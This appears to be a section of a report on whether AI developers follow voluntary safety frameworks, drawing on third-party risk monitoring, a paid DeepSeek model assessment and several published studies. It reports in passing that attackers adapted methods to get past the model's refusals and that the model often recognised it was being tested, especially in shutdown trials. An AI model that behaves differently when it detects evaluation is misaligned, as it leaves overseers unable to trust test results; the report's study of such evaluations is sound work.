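Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 and runs it as its own project. The platform tracks models from 15 leading developers around the world and doesn't depend on companies coming forward. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

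In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had released a new version of the platform three weeks earlier, so a change of method may explain part of the increase.

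Risk can also rise when a company keeps all its commitments, for example if its model becomes twice as good at finding software flaws and the safeguards stay the same. The indices are therefore better evidence of whether voluntary measures are keeping up with the technology than of whether companies carry them out.

DeepSeek went further than its commitments required when it paid Concordia AI to test its V4 Pro model. The two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model was much safer than its predecessor and less capable of serious harm than the strongest models in the comparison.

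They also published results unfavorable to their client. When attackers adapted their methods to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk. DeepSeek's guardrails on the hosted version restored 18 to 47 points.

The testers could reach the model only through DeepSeek's API, its interface for outside software, so they could not inspect the company's training or internal controls. The model also often recognised that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown trials, which makes those results less reliable. If the 0813 in the model's name is a release date, the report came out more than three months after launch. The report is still better evidence of how the company behaves than a signature on a voluntary framework.

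### Evidence about the named frameworks

There is little direct evidence that companies use the national frameworks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but unevenly and more slowly than they are deploying the technology. An organisation can also have such a policy without using the NIST AI RMF. Dhiman reports that American procurement offices increasingly expect suppliers to follow NIST, but a supplier that says it is "aligned" with NIST may not have changed its practices.

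Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 assessment by Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke that measured AI companies against the NIST AI RMF. It predates NIST's generative AI profile and was done from outside the companies, so it can't show how many organisations have adopted the framework. The best evidence for Singapore is that companies have taken part in its testing sandbox. Those companies volunteered, so they may well be more careful than the rest.

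In China, the clearest example of companies using a TC260 document is still the chatbot tests used in official filing. TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework less than three months ago, so it is too early to expect much use of it by companies.

DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 shows how hard it is to trace a company's practice to one text. Its four risks closely match those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and its title uses "systemic risk", which is also the EU's term. But TC260 discusses all four risks too. DeepSeek may have drawn on either text, or on what other developers had already published.

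A better study would ask a random sample of companies for records. For example, a hospital supplier that used TC260's five risk levels should be able to show which level it gave its triage assistant, when, and who approved it. A company with no such record probably didn't use the scale to make decisions.

### Why companies comply, or don't

Customers are the most obvious source of pressure. All sixteen companies in the White House study described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Fifteen also described unsuitable uses for their models, which helps buyers and may protect the seller from complaints. Customers have less reason to ask whether a developer screens its staff for people who might steal model weights, and only Anthropic mentioned such a programme.

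Reputation works in a similar way. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessments, particularly when a bad result could make it harder to recruit staff or deal with regulators. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Pressure from fellow members may have helped raise the six companies' scores, but they are also among the richest developers and have more staff to do the work and document it.

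A company's reputation improves as soon as it makes a promise and suffers only if someone notices that the promise was broken, which encourages ambitious announcements. Assessments like these are therefore more valuable than their modest claims suggest, because without them hardly anyone would check whether companies keep their promises.

Expected regulation seems a stronger incentive, though it is hard to separate from the others. A company that already has a safety framework is better prepared if a law makes one compulsory, as California's did, and has had a chance to influence that law. DeepSeek may have wanted both advantages when it published its rules for releasing model weights, since the Chinese government was thought to be considering tiers of its own at the time.

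Insurers could reward compliance by charging less for cover, as they do for buildings with sprinklers, but none of the studies here tests whether they do this for AI. Insurers would need enough claims data to tell whether companies that follow a framework cause fewer losses, and AI has a short claims history.

The cost of compliance discourages companies from following voluntary frameworks. The best evidence comes from the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, on which the sixteen companies averaged only 34% and half scored zero. A company that offers rewards has every reason to say so, so those that don't mention them probably don't offer them. The rewards cost little compared with training a model, but someone also has to read the reports and fix the flaws.

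The effect of competition is harder to measure. Several companies in SaferAI's assessment judge their risks relative to what competitors have released, which has the same weakness as DeepSeek's lower tiers. But Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that OpenAI had paused internal training of models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

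Those delays presumably cost money, so they are better evidence of commitment than another policy document. But the companies announced the delays themselves, and both are among the leaders, which can absorb a two-month delay more easily than a company trying to catch up. Liu doubts that companies will strictly apply rules they wrote once safety conflicts with commercial interests.

Companies that grade themselves can also settle such conflicts in private. Seven of the twelve developers in SaferAI's assessment scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a role similar to an executive risk officer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies were arranging outside reviews, but that these too were "far from independent".

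DeepSeek's contract with Concordia AI dealt with only part of this problem, because DeepSeek chose the tester and can choose another next time. A regulator or industry body could remove that advantage by assigning testers from an approved list and charging the developer a standard fee.
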